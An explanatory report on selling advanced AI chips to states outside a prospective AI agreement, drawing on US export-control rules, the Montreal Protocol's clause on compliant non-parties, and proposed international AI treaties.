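# Conditional access to advanced AI chips for states outside an AI agreement

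## What does it mean to sell advanced chips to a state outside an AI agreement?

Advanced AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Governments that joined an agreement to limit dangerous AI (its parties) would have to decide who may buy these chips. They could refuse to sell to states that have not joined (outside states), leave that trade unrestricted, or sell to outside states that accept certain duties and let someone check that they keep them. No AI agreement with this last kind of trade rule is in force, so the evidence comes from older treaties and from US licensing of chip exports.

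### Why chips give a supplier leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that four properties make chips useful for governing AI. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialized chips in one data center, which draws so much power that outsiders can detect it. Withholding a physical chip is much easier than keeping people from data, algorithms or finished models. Governments can measure computing power and verify reports of it. A few firms dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

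Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset shows that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. All but Huawei are American. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though some of their chips are in data centers abroad.

Training the most capable AI models takes a very large number of chips. Chip capacity is usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. World capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The largest data center that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 had roughly 700,000, used about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI found that the capacity of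 the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A few hundred smuggled chips would therefore not be enough for a state to train the most capable models. Withholding chips does less to limit a state's use of finished models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

People without access to company records can count chips only roughly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* relies on satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI also has to estimate sales figures, often with wide uncertainty, and notes that companies mostly do not disclose exact numbers. A government that can demand chip designers' sales records has better information.

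### Export controls, licenses and the measure of a chip

An export control is a legal restriction on sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. An export license is a government's permission for a particular export, and it may carry conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

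The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to confirm that the rules cover the item, find its category on a control list and check whether any general prohibition applies. The exporter then looks up the destination in a country chart and screens the recipient. If the chart shows a license requirement, the exporter must apply for a license unless the export qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. For AI chips, the application must include a purchase order and the total computing power of the shipment, and BIS generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered, according to the regulations as reproduced on CustomsMobile. Each license therefore gives the government a record of how much computing power it has approved for export, and to whom.

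BIS judges an application according to its review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular sale.

A state's access to advanced chips depends heavily on its Country Group and can change quickly if it is reclassified. US export rules sort states into these groups, which are listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A:5 is the most favored. Group D:5 contains states under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain states that raise concerns about national security and missile technology, respectively. A state can belong to several groups. Under the October 2023 chip rule, for example, an advanced AI chip needed a license for any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 unless the state also belonged to A:5 or A:6.

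The rules also need a way to say which chips count as advanced. They use total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so datasheet speeds usually include it already. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

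Nvidia's current Rubin processor makes a convenient example. These are the speeds that NVIDIA publishes for it, with the TPP that follows:

| Size of number | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 35,000 | 140,000 |
| 8 bits | 17,500 | 140,000 |
| 16 bits | 4,000 | 64,000 |

The Rubin's TPP is therefore 140,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, but that figure assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The rule counts only the speed without this shortcut.

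The October 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, which a Rubin exceeds about 29 times over. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance for their area, so that buyers cannot avoid the rule by ordering many small chips. TPP doesn't measure memory, which matters a good deal for running a model. So when BIS opened case-by-case review for some sales to China in January 2026, it set ceilings on both TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second), and the Rubin far exceeds both.

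### Free-riding, and the trouble with a total ban

An agreement that restrains only its parties invites free-riding, because a state outside it can benefit from the parties' restraint without giving anything up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten states can restrain its AI developers. Doing so loses the state 3 units of benefit but makes all ten states safer by an amount worth 1 unit each. If all ten restrain their developers, each gains 10 units and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A state that stays out while the other nine go ahead gains 9 and loses nothing. Every state has the same incentive to stay out, but if they all do, none of them gains anything. Staying out would become the worse choice if it also brought a loss of more than 2 units, and losing access to chips could be such a loss.

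The example makes the agreement look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the amount of AI work in the outside state stays the same. In practice, a developer barred from training a certain model in a party's territory could build or rent a data center in an outside state. The developer would not need to receive any chips, because it could use them over a network. For years, US controls did not cover this kind of use, known as remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power in this way. A November 2026 rule narrowed the gap by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that give companies from arms-embargoed states access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent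 of about 86 Rubins.

A total ban on chip sales to outside states solves both problems if the important suppliers are parties to the agreement. An outside state cannot build a frontier data center, so the work cannot move there, and staying out becomes a serious disadvantage.

But a state that is banned from buying chips would not have to admit inspectors or report the chips it already holds, or any that smugglers bring in. It would also have a strong reason to look for another supplier. If China stayed out of the agreement, a ban would send orders to Huawei and help fund a rival industry that the parties couldn't control. The strength of this objection depends on how many good chips that industry can make. If China joined the agreement, most of the objection would no longer apply, and the main drawback of a ban would be the lack of supervision.

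### Selling on verified terms

The remaining option is to sell chips to outside buyers who accept access terms, meaning the security and safeguard duties that come with the chips, and to verify that the buyers comply. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, set a precedent by letting parties trade with non-parties found to be in full compliance. Access terms need not match treaty duties, which are everything the AI agreement requires of a party. Conditional access schemes can differ in which duties they impose, on whom, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

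A scheme can impose two kinds of terms on the buyer. Security terms are meant to keep unauthorized parties from getting or using the chips and the models on them. They require the buyer to prevent diversion (the movement of chips to a person or place the license did not allow), screen remote users, and guard against the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Safeguard terms limit what the buyer itself may train or run, for example by capping the size of a training run or requiring the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities before using it.

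The distinction matters because a buyer can keep every security term and still use chips it lawfully owns to train a model that the agreement forbids its parties to train. Security terms alone would stop chips from leaking to third parties, but would let the buyer free-ride on the parties' restraint. Safeguard terms address the purpose of the agreement but are harder to check. An inspector can confirm that the chips are still in the building by counting them, but has to know what they have been computing to enforce a cap on training.

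The conditions under which Washington now considers chip sales to China mostly concern security. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 must show that the buyer screens its customers and has physical security. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. Existing bans on military uses and users still apply, and are the closest of these terms to a safeguard. BIS's listed conditions do not limit how capable a civilian model the buyer may train.

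The duties can fall on a state or on a company. A state can pass laws, admit inspectors and bind every firm in its territory, while a company can answer only for its own sites. But a supplier can examine a company more closely, and can stop selling to it without punishing a whole country. US rules combine both approaches. When the United Arab Emirates moved into Group A:5 in July 2026, its government and a list of approved companies gained license-free access to AI chips, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. License requirements can also depend on a company's nationality. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license even if it takes delivery in Singapore or Malaysia, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2026).

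The certifier is the body that decides whether a buyer meets the terms. Under the January 2026 rule for China, the supplier's side does this work. The exporter certifies that the conditions hold, and BIS confirms the relevant facts by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment before it leaves, but the laboratory does not check the buyer's later conduct. An AI agreement could instead give the decision to its parties jointly or to an international body.

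If a buyer breaches the conditions of a sale, the supplier's simplest response is to refuse the next license. It cannot easily take back chips it has already delivered. Refusal still hurts a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier. If the capacity of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months, a buyer cut off just after matching it would have an eighth of the leader's capacity 21 months later. During that time, however, the buyer could use the chips it had for whatever it liked.

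The American examples are all national export policy, not trade rules under a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aims as protecting US national security and promoting the adoption of American technology abroad. A foreign buyer who satisfies BIS has met the conditions of one government, which can change them on its own. It did so with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule was meant to give access to chips and models to destinations willing to accept safety and security measures, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Four months later a new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it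 formally rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

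## How did the Montreal Protocol let compliant non-parties keep trading?

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to limit the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A state outside the treaty could have expanded its production while the parties cut theirs, so Article 4 bars parties from trading in these chemicals with non-parties. Paragraph 8 of that article lets parties trade with a compliant non-party, a state that has not joined but that the parties formally find to meet the treaty's requirements.

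### The ban and its exception

Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties by 1 January 1990. The 1987 text was less strict on exports. From 1993, it barred developing parties from exporting to non-parties, while developed parties could still export but could no longer subtract those exports from their own consumption. The 1990 London Amendment replaced these rules with a ban on all parties exporting to non-parties. Article 4 also restricts imports of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and requires parties to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

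The exception expanded along with the ban. In 1987 it covered only imports from a compliant non-party. The amended paragraph, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in *Decision XXIV/2*, also covers exports to that state. The export provision mattered most to a country with no chemical industry of its own, and it is the part of the exception that resembles a sale of chips.

Only a Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's annual conference, can grant the exception. A country that wants to sell can't decide for itself that a non-party complies, whereas in US chip licensing the supplier's government decides alone.

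The outside state must fully comply with the limits on production and consumption and with Article 4, which requires it to refuse to trade with other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy from a party and resell to a state under the ban.

Paragraph 8 does not mention Article 5, which let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. The Hong Kong government (1993), which was seeking an exemption, understood that applicants had to meet the schedule for developed countries. On that reading, such a country faced stricter limits outside the treaty than inside it. It also received no money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which supports developing parties. A rich state that complied without joining, however, did not have to contribute to the Fund, for which UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) records a budget of $510 million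 for 1994 to 1996.

The state must also submit the annual figures for production, imports and exports that Article 7 requires of parties. The paragraph does not require inspections. It lifts only some of the restrictions in Article 4. Parties may resume trade in the chemicals and in products containing them, but they must still discourage exports of the technology to make the chemicals. The equivalent for AI would be to sell an outside state finished chips but withhold the machines that make them.

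These access terms are much closer to treaty duties than the conditions in current US chip rules. They are mainly safeguard terms. A chip agreement modeled on paragraph 8 would require an outside state to keep the same limits on AI training as the parties.

### Fairness and trade law

The exception addresses two concerns about the ban, the first of which is fairness. A state that has made every cut the treaty requires does no more harm to the ozone layer than a party does, so cutting off its supplies would punish it only for not signing. Some states had not signed for reasons that had little to do with ozone, as Hong Kong's case shows below.

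The other is trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) normally forbids a government to treat one member's goods worse than another's. Article XX(b) allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, if they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. A compliant non-party could argue that its conditions were the same as a party's. The parties can answer that paragraph 8 lets them exempt such a state. Hong Kong still cites Article XX(b) for its controls on trade in these chemicals, according to the WTO's *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)*.

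A state can meet every limit and still remain under the trade ban because it has not submitted its data, because the parties' annual meeting is months away, or because the parties choose not to act. In 1993 the parties left several states in that position.

### The first applicants

The Ozone Secretariat's list, UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, contains nine decisions, taken between 1992 and 2012. (The Roman numeral in a decision's name is the number of the meeting that took it.)

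Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, the parties made Colombia the first non-party exempt from the trade restrictions. Colombia had sent its data to both the secretariat and the meeting. The exemption began on 1 January 1993 and was to last until the Protocol entered into force for Colombia, with no fixed end date or yearly review. Colombia was still a non-party in November 1993.

At the same meeting, held in Copenhagen in November 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* offered a broader, provisional exemption to any non-party that declared itself in full compliance and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. The exemption covered only the bans on exports to non-parties, so applicants could buy from parties but gained no new right to sell to them. It was to last until the next meeting, which would make a final decision after hearing from the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that examines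 compliance problems and makes recommendations.

At this stage the parties did not ask applicants to promise that they would join.

Hong Kong needed such an exemption because Britain, which governed it, could not extend the London Amendment to the territory on schedule. The new obligations would continue after the 1997 handover, so Britain consulted China, which received the proposal in October 1992 but gave no substantive answer before the planned starting date of 1 January 1993. Hong Kong had kept within the amendment's limits since 1991, and it avoided the trade restrictions by sending its figures through the British Foreign Office in early March 1993. China agreed to the extension on 3 June.

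In an annex headed *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, an official worked out what data Hong Kong had to send. For the main CFCs, it needed production, import and export figures for 1986, the base year, and for each control period since July 1989. Production and consumption could not exceed their 1986 levels in either of the first two periods, which lasted twelve months each. The third period lasted eighteen months, so the limit was 150% of the 1986 level, the same monthly rate. To demonstrate compliance with Article 4, Hong Kong also had to split its exports between parties and non-parties and show that it had imported none of these CFCs from non-parties since 1 January 1990.

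The Implementation Committee judged the applications in Geneva on 26 August 1993. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993) lists 22 applicants. Some had not joined the Protocol. Others had joined it but not the London Amendment, so they counted as non-parties for the substances the amendment had added.

| Applicant's position | Data satisfied the Committee | Committee wanted more information |
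|---|---|---|
| Outside the Protocol | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname |
| Outside the London Amendment only | Belgium, Hong Kong, Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia | Malta |

The review cannot have been deep. Seven of the ten members attended, the applications were one item among several, and the meeting closed at 4:15 p.m. The only fault the Committee recorded was that some reports had gaps. This fits what Victor (1996) found in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. Up to the end of 1995, nearly all of the Committee's work on data concerned missing figures, and it paid little attention to the quality of the figures it received.

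The Committee was not much stricter with parties than with non-parties. Only 55 of the 100 parties required to report had met their obligations, and twelve that had ratified before the end of 1991, including Italy and Iran, had sent no data. A non-party therefore had to submit data to buy chemicals that some parties could buy without submitting any.

The parties made their final decision, UNEP's *Decision V/3*, in Bangkok in November 1993, and it was much narrower than the offer made a year earlier. They told the states outside the Protocol that the trade restrictions applied to them. Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Viet Nam had satisfied the Committee three months before, but the parties did not extend their exemption and gave no reason in the decision. They extended it for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for more time to finish ratifying the London Amendment. Each of these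 four had to send figures for 1993 by March 1994. The parties added that they would grant future exemptions of this kind only in accordance with paragraph 8, which suggests that they thought the provisional scheme had been too loose.

By October 1994 only Poland and Turkey still had the exemption. *Decision VI/4* (1994), in the environmental law database ECOLEX, records that the parties accepted both countries' figures for 1993, asked for new ones by March 1995, and welcomed their intention to ratify that year. States still needed full compliance and good data to keep the exemption, but every state that kept it after 1993 under these decisions was also moving toward ratifying the amendment.

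The Committee took up the default rule again in August 1995, when it discussed former communist countries that had not joined. According to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002), it decided that a party trading with these countries was breaking the Protocol. It urged the countries to ratify or at least send paragraph 8 data so that they might be able to import. Non-parties therefore had to prove their compliance before a party could sell to them.

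Two applicants with clean records later had trouble complying. Poland was in full compliance for 1993, but Victor recounts that it was one of five countries whose imminent noncompliance came before the Committee in 1995. Lithuania satisfied the Committee in 1993 and later joined the Protocol, but by 1998 it was among the parties in breach. The earlier findings may well have been correct. The limit on CFCs in developed countries fell from the 1986 level to a quarter of it in 1994 and to zero in 1996, so a country could meet it one year and miss it soon afterwards. This is a good argument for short exemptions.

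### Parties that had not accepted an amendment

The later uses of paragraph 8 all concerned states that were already parties to the Protocol. Because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, paragraph 9 of Article 4 treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical, even if it joined the treaty years earlier.

Industry adopted hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production. Parties to the Beijing Amendment had to stop trading in HCFCs with non-parties on 1 January 2004, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a state that had accepted only the Copenhagen controls counted as a non-party.

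In 2003 the parties settled on a single reading in UNEP's *Decision XV/3*. Developed countries needed both amendments, while developing countries were to be exempt from the ban until 2016, when their own HCFC limits were due to begin. A developed country that had not ratified in time could avoid being treated as a non-party until the end of the 2005 meeting if it declared by 31 March 2004 that it intended to ratify as soon as possible, certified its compliance with the earlier controls, and sent data. This was easier than qualifying under paragraph 8, because the state certified itself and no meeting had to make a finding. Even so, Latvia missed the deadline, according to the Committee's comments published by UNEP.

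Belgium, Poland and Portugal had used this route but still had not ratified when it closed. The parties then used paragraph 8. In UNEP's *Decision XVII/3* they found all three in full compliance, based on the countries' data and a review by the Implementation Committee, and granted them an exemption. It ran from 17 December 2005 until the end of the next annual meeting. UNEP's *Decision XVII/4* gave Tajikistan the same terms. All four had told the secretariat that ratification was under way.

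Developing countries needed the clause later, because the parties brought those countries' first HCFC limits forward from 2016 to 2013. This removed the reason for temporarily protecting them from the ban, and the parties annulled that protection in 2008, as UNEP records. In 2012 the parties exempted Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua for a year. The Implementation Committee had not specifically considered most of these cases under paragraph 8, so the parties relied on its general report, which showed that the countries were in compliance. Other developing countries could get the same one-year exemption by declaring their intention to ratify, certifying compliance and sending data by 31 March 2013.

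The 2012 decision also created a regular procedure for states that needed a longer exemption. The state applies to the secretariat before the Committee meets, the Committee reviews its data and makes a recommendation, and the parties reconsider the request each year. The parties took twenty years to write this procedure down. An AI agreement would need one from the start if its parties expected to add duties as models improved, since a state might accept the original terms but hesitate over the additions.

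The states that used the clause did eventually join. By November 2012 all 197 parties had ratified the Protocol and the London and Copenhagen Amendments, according to UNEP's *Decision XXIV/1*. Two years later, only Mauritania had not ratified the Beijing Amendment. States that never received an exemption joined too, so the record can't show that access encouraged anyone to join. But a few years of access under paragraph 8 did not keep any of the exempted states out for good, and most of them had already said that they meant to ratify. The precedent therefore supports temporary access as a bridge into an AI agreement better than it supports letting states buy chips indefinitely without ever joining, which some outside states might want.

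Non-parties have much longer to prepare for the newest trade ban. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, which the UK government published in 2024, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), later substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. It came into force on 1 January 2019, but its ban on HFC trade with non-parties starts fourteen years later, on 1 January 2033. The paragraph 8 exception will also apply to this ban. The largest AI data centers are growing so fast that a delay of that length would defeat the purpose of a chip ban.

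### Taiwan

Taiwan could not join the treaty as the states above did. The Protocol is open only to states and to regional economic organizations such as the European Union. The United Nations, which receives the ratifications, does not treat Taiwan as a state. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a Taiwanese research body, attended the 1993 meeting in Bangkok, where it was listed as an observer alongside companies, trade associations and campaign groups.

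Paragraph 8 seems designed for a government that can comply but can't join. Yet Taiwan appears in none of the exemptions, nor among the 22 applicants that the Committee listed in 1993. Part of the difficulty is that both the ban and the exception refer to a "State not party", so a government that did not recognize Taiwan as a state could argue that neither applied to it. Britain could file data for Hong Kong, which was not a state either, but the only party with a claim to speak for Taiwan was China.

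This ambiguity was workable in the ozone treaty but would not be in an AI agreement, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The rules on supply would have to bind Taiwan before anyone discussed what it might buy. An AI agreement could follow the World Trade Organization, which admits separate customs territories as well as states and which Taiwan joined as a customs territory in 2002.

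### How far the comparison with chips holds

Chips resemble CFCs in being physical goods that cross borders and come from a limited number of producers. Suppliers' records can therefore be set against buyers'. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) gives the treaty's definition:

consumption = production + imports − exports.

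A state without a CFC factory produces no CFCs, so its consumption is its imports minus its exports. If it reports importing 100 tonnes and exporting 10, its consumption is 90 tonnes, and the countries that sold it the 100 tonnes can confirm the import figure. The same calculation would work for chips. Licensing helps with both the chemicals and chips. In 1993, a UNEP official told the Implementation Committee that the most reliable data came from countries that required a special license to import the chemicals.

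A country's CFC consumption closely tracks the harm it causes, because most of the CFCs eventually escape into the air. A count of chips measures only what their owner could do with them. Two outside states might each import 100,000 advanced chips, with one using them to run office software and customer service and the other training a model that the agreement forbids. The data that Article 7 requires would not show which state was which.

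Victor observed that data quality had not become a serious problem under the Montreal Protocol because of the nature of the chemicals and of the treaty's commitments. He expected more difficulty in a climate treaty, where compliance might be harder to measure. AI training is even harder to measure, since a state has reason to hide it and it leaves no trace in customs records. The Committee checked that the forms were complete, which was tolerable for CFCs but would be almost no evidence that a state was complying with a cap on training.

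Article 4 also told the parties to consider banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that the vast majority of these goods could not be identified by any technical means, and that identifying the rest would be extremely complicated and expensive. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties accepted that a ban was not feasible at that stage. The identification problem is worse for AI services, because a model's answer does not show where the model was trained, on whose chips, or within what limits, and it crosses the border over a network.

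The ozone exception also had a limited life, because the treaty was closing down the market. A developed country that kept to the CFC schedule could consume none after 1996, apart from uses that the parties agreed were essential. A state that complied from outside the treaty therefore kept access only to a supply that was about to end, so it had little to gain by staying out and the parties had little to fear if it did. Buyers want more chips every year, however, so a chip exemption would grow more valuable the longer a state held it.

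Finally, a country that relies on CFCs has to keep buying them, because refrigerators leak and aerosol cans run out, whereas computing does not use up a chip. Stocks can soften a cut-off for a while. The parties ended halon production for developed countries in 1994 partly because they had enough recycled halon for the remaining uses, but each release from a fire extinguisher reduces the stock. If an outside state imported 100,000 chips a year for three years and then lost its exemption, it would still have nearly all 300,000. The one-year exemptions of 2005 and 2012 gave the parties leverage because the buyer would soon need more, but a one-year exemption for chips would let members of an AI agreement withhold only the next shipment.

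## What do proposed AI agreements say about states that stay outside?

Two of the main proposals for an AI agreement would let a state buy chips once an international body found that it complied. This would have nearly the same effect as the ozone treaty's clause on compliant non-parties, which none of the main proposals copies. Other proposals reserve chips for members and rely on benefits or threats to persuade more states to join.

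### Selling to states that comply

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for how well they regulate civilian AI. Participating governments would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to those states.

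The import ban would be hard to apply because products made with AI, like goods made with CFCs, are hard to identify. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export rule would probably have most of the effect.

To be certified for access, a state would have to license large AI models, the companies that train them and the data centers they use. The suggested threshold for a model is 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. For a data center, it is about 1,000 chips. A data center operator would have to account for every chip it bought, guard models against theft, and report customers who trained frontier models.

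The organization would also judge whether the state could enforce its own laws. Trager and colleagues borrow this idea from the Financial Action Task Force, which uses 11 outcomes to assess states' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of states with weak controls.

The penalties would come from each participant's own trade laws, so the organization would not need treaty powers. A state could be certified without signing anything, so the plan needs no exception for compliant non-parties. After a lead time, the organization could also require every certified state to adopt the same trade restrictions, just as the ozone clause requires a compliant non-party to refuse to trade with other non-parties.

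Trager and colleagues argue that this requirement would reverse the usual enforcement problem. States normally need the political will to punish a violator, but here they would have to act together to avoid punishing one. The weakness is that the system would depend on a few large markets. If one of them left, others might drop their restrictions too.

Trager and colleagues expect that a state would need certification to buy chips but that certification would not guarantee a sale, since governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. A state could meet every AI standard and still be refused chips because the US government distrusted its military. The ozone clause did not oblige anyone to sell CFCs either, but sellers had less reason to refuse.

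*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), written in September 2024, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and check that states kept them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which ties exports of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) safeguards.

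Under this division, a state could accept the agency's safeguards and buy chips without joining the agreement that governs the trade. But Belfield is inconsistent about what is required of buyers. In some passages a buyer must be compliant, while in others it must also participate in the agency or sign a commitment. The difference would matter to Taiwan, which might be able to comply but not to join.

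Belfield also suggests that manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which would make it hard to combine thousands of them for a large training run. Parties could then sell these chips to outside states that they would not trust with normal ones. The ozone treaty had no equivalent, because nobody could make a version of a CFC that was safe to sell to non-parties.

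The paper names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent the scheme, because they did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI. According to the paper, the agency would likely consist of US allies without China, at least at first. China could still gain from the agreement, which would offer it a way to regain access to chips that export controls had cut off.

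### Keeping chips for members

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies lead a group of states with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and prevent non-members from undercutting them. The measures against undercutting would include export controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of dangerous models.

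Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would keep outsiders from developing, acquiring or using high-risk models "except under conditions multilaterally set" by the members. This exception could become an ozone clause, with members deciding jointly, as the ozone parties did. But it concerns models more than chips, and O'Keefe describes no conditions and no way for outsiders to apply.

The main offer to outside states is membership, which would be open to most states that accept the three commitments. Membership benefits could include subsidized use of AI models, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. O'Keefe worries that a state might receive chips and model weights as benefits, then leave the group and keep them. Reserving capacity in another member's data center would mostly avoid this problem, because the host could switch it off.

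The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold vetoes on its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and approve their transfer.

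Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. Article VI is slightly less strict, placing sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties under a presumption of denial. This allows exceptions in principle, but the draft sets no test for a non-party to qualify for one.

The draft also restricts sales of ordinary chips. Parties could sell to a non-party chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology only if the Technical Body authorized and tracked the sale. This would cover the main processors in modern phones and laptops. It would give the coalition considerable leverage over an outside state, but would also make it responsible for overseeing a huge volume of harmless trade.

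Scher and colleagues note that the sales rule would not stop a non-party from remotely using chips in a party's data center, where the coalition would monitor them, but they add that parties could ban this too. Renting chips this way is a form of conditional access. Its practical advantage over a sale is that the supplier keeps the chips and can end the service at once, though the outside state would have to accept depending on the supplier.

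An outside state that tried to build superintelligence could lose its supplies and also face "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Any party with credible evidence of the attempt could take these actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers, but parties should normally try sanctions and other measures first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that parties need not enforce the ban on non-parties themselves, but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.

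Scher and colleagues are this strict because they think one failure anywhere could be fatal. If, to use invented numbers, 20 outside buyers each had a 1% chance per year of secretly breaking their terms, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 87%. But 20 signatories with the same odds would be just as dangerous, so the argument counts against letting anyone hold many chips and does not show that a monitored data center is riskier because its host has not signed.

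A better reason to exclude non-parties is that the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An outside state could let inspectors monitor all its chips and still publish methods that made the limits useless. A true equivalent of the ozone clause would therefore also have to hold outside states to the research rules, including interviews with their scientists.

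Such a state would have nearly all of a party's duties, but it might still prefer to stay outside because the Executive Council could amend the agreement by its own consensus. An ordinary party could then be bound by changes it had never accepted, unlike a party to the Montreal Protocol.

The draft's commentary on Taiwan comes closest to recognizing a compliant non-party. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. This arrangement would need an explicit exception, because Article I would otherwise deny chip factories to a non-party, and China could probably veto it.

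*The Closing Window* (2026) builds on this draft and describes a regime where only monitored data centers receive new chips. A monitored data center in an outside state might qualify under that wording, but the regime also requires states to limit training and research. The paper adds that if someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor models being run, even on small clusters. Terms that were strict enough when the chips were delivered could therefore become too weak while the chips were still in use.

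### The coalition that already exists

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains. The United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to the technology policy institute ITIF (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, the European Union and Canada among the guests at the launch. Nine more parties joined in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

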